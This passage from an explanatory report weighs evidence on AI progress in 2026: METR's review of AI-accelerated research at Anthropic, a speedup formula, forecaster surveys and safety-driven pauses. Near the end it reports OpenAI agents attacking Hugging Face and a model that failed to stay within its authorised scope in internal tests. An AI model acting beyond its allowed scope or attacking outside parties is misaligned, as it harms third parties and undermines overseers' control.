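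Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its benchmarks cover easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the speedup look larger than it is. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

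In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if it were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speedup is:

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the total speedup would be only 2 times. Going faster than that would require AI to take over more of the work, and some of what remains is waiting for experiments to run. METR found no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

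Evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is mixed. Anthropic concluded in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model didn't meet its threshold for dramatically accelerating research. Mowshowitz disputes this because METR had published its estimate only days earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

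Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. But as described earlier, OpenAI's research agents still often needed human help with tasks lasting several hours. AI assistance is probably a new source of progress, but so far it mostly speeds up human researchers and may do little more than offset the growing difficulty of further improvements.

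### What forecasters expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of its panel of AI experts and people with good forecasting records. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. These late dates don't imply a plateau, because the survey's definition requires AI to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Slow progress in one field could therefore delay AGI for decades while the rest advanced. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

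The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In an April 2026 update, its forecasters estimated that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Mowshowitz argues from METR's findings at Anthropic that the acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario. But Eli Lifland, one of the project's researchers, told Epoch AI that the project's forecasting model uses the ECI to estimate how fast software improves. The project's forecasts therefore aren't independent evidence that the ECI will keep rising.

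The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, allows for a plateau as well as for continued or faster progress. The range is wide because forecasters can measure the current trend fairly well but have much less evidence about how long it will last.

### Pauses on safety grounds

Safety concerns, rather than weak results, caused some of the delays in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, after another incident, it said it would pause training and other work that let its most capable models use tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

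A technical plateau, in which developers spend more and gain less, differs from a pause, in which they choose to spend less or to withhold a finished model from the public. OpenAI's stated reasons for its interruptions were about how its agents used their abilities, not a lack of ability. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which improved on GPT-6 Astra despite the interruptions.

A company could still use safety as an excuse for withholding a disappointing model. Outsiders can test that suspicion by looking at later releases, or independent evaluators can examine the unreleased models. METR examined unreleased models at Anthropic and found that including them made progress look faster. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised an earlier estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

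Epoch AI's index doesn't include models that developers don't release, so a pause in releases can look like a plateau. If companies hold back their best systems in 2027, the index could flatten in the year Ord expects a slowdown, even if the technology is still improving. To judge his forecast, we would need to know how much computation developers used and how their unreleased models performed.
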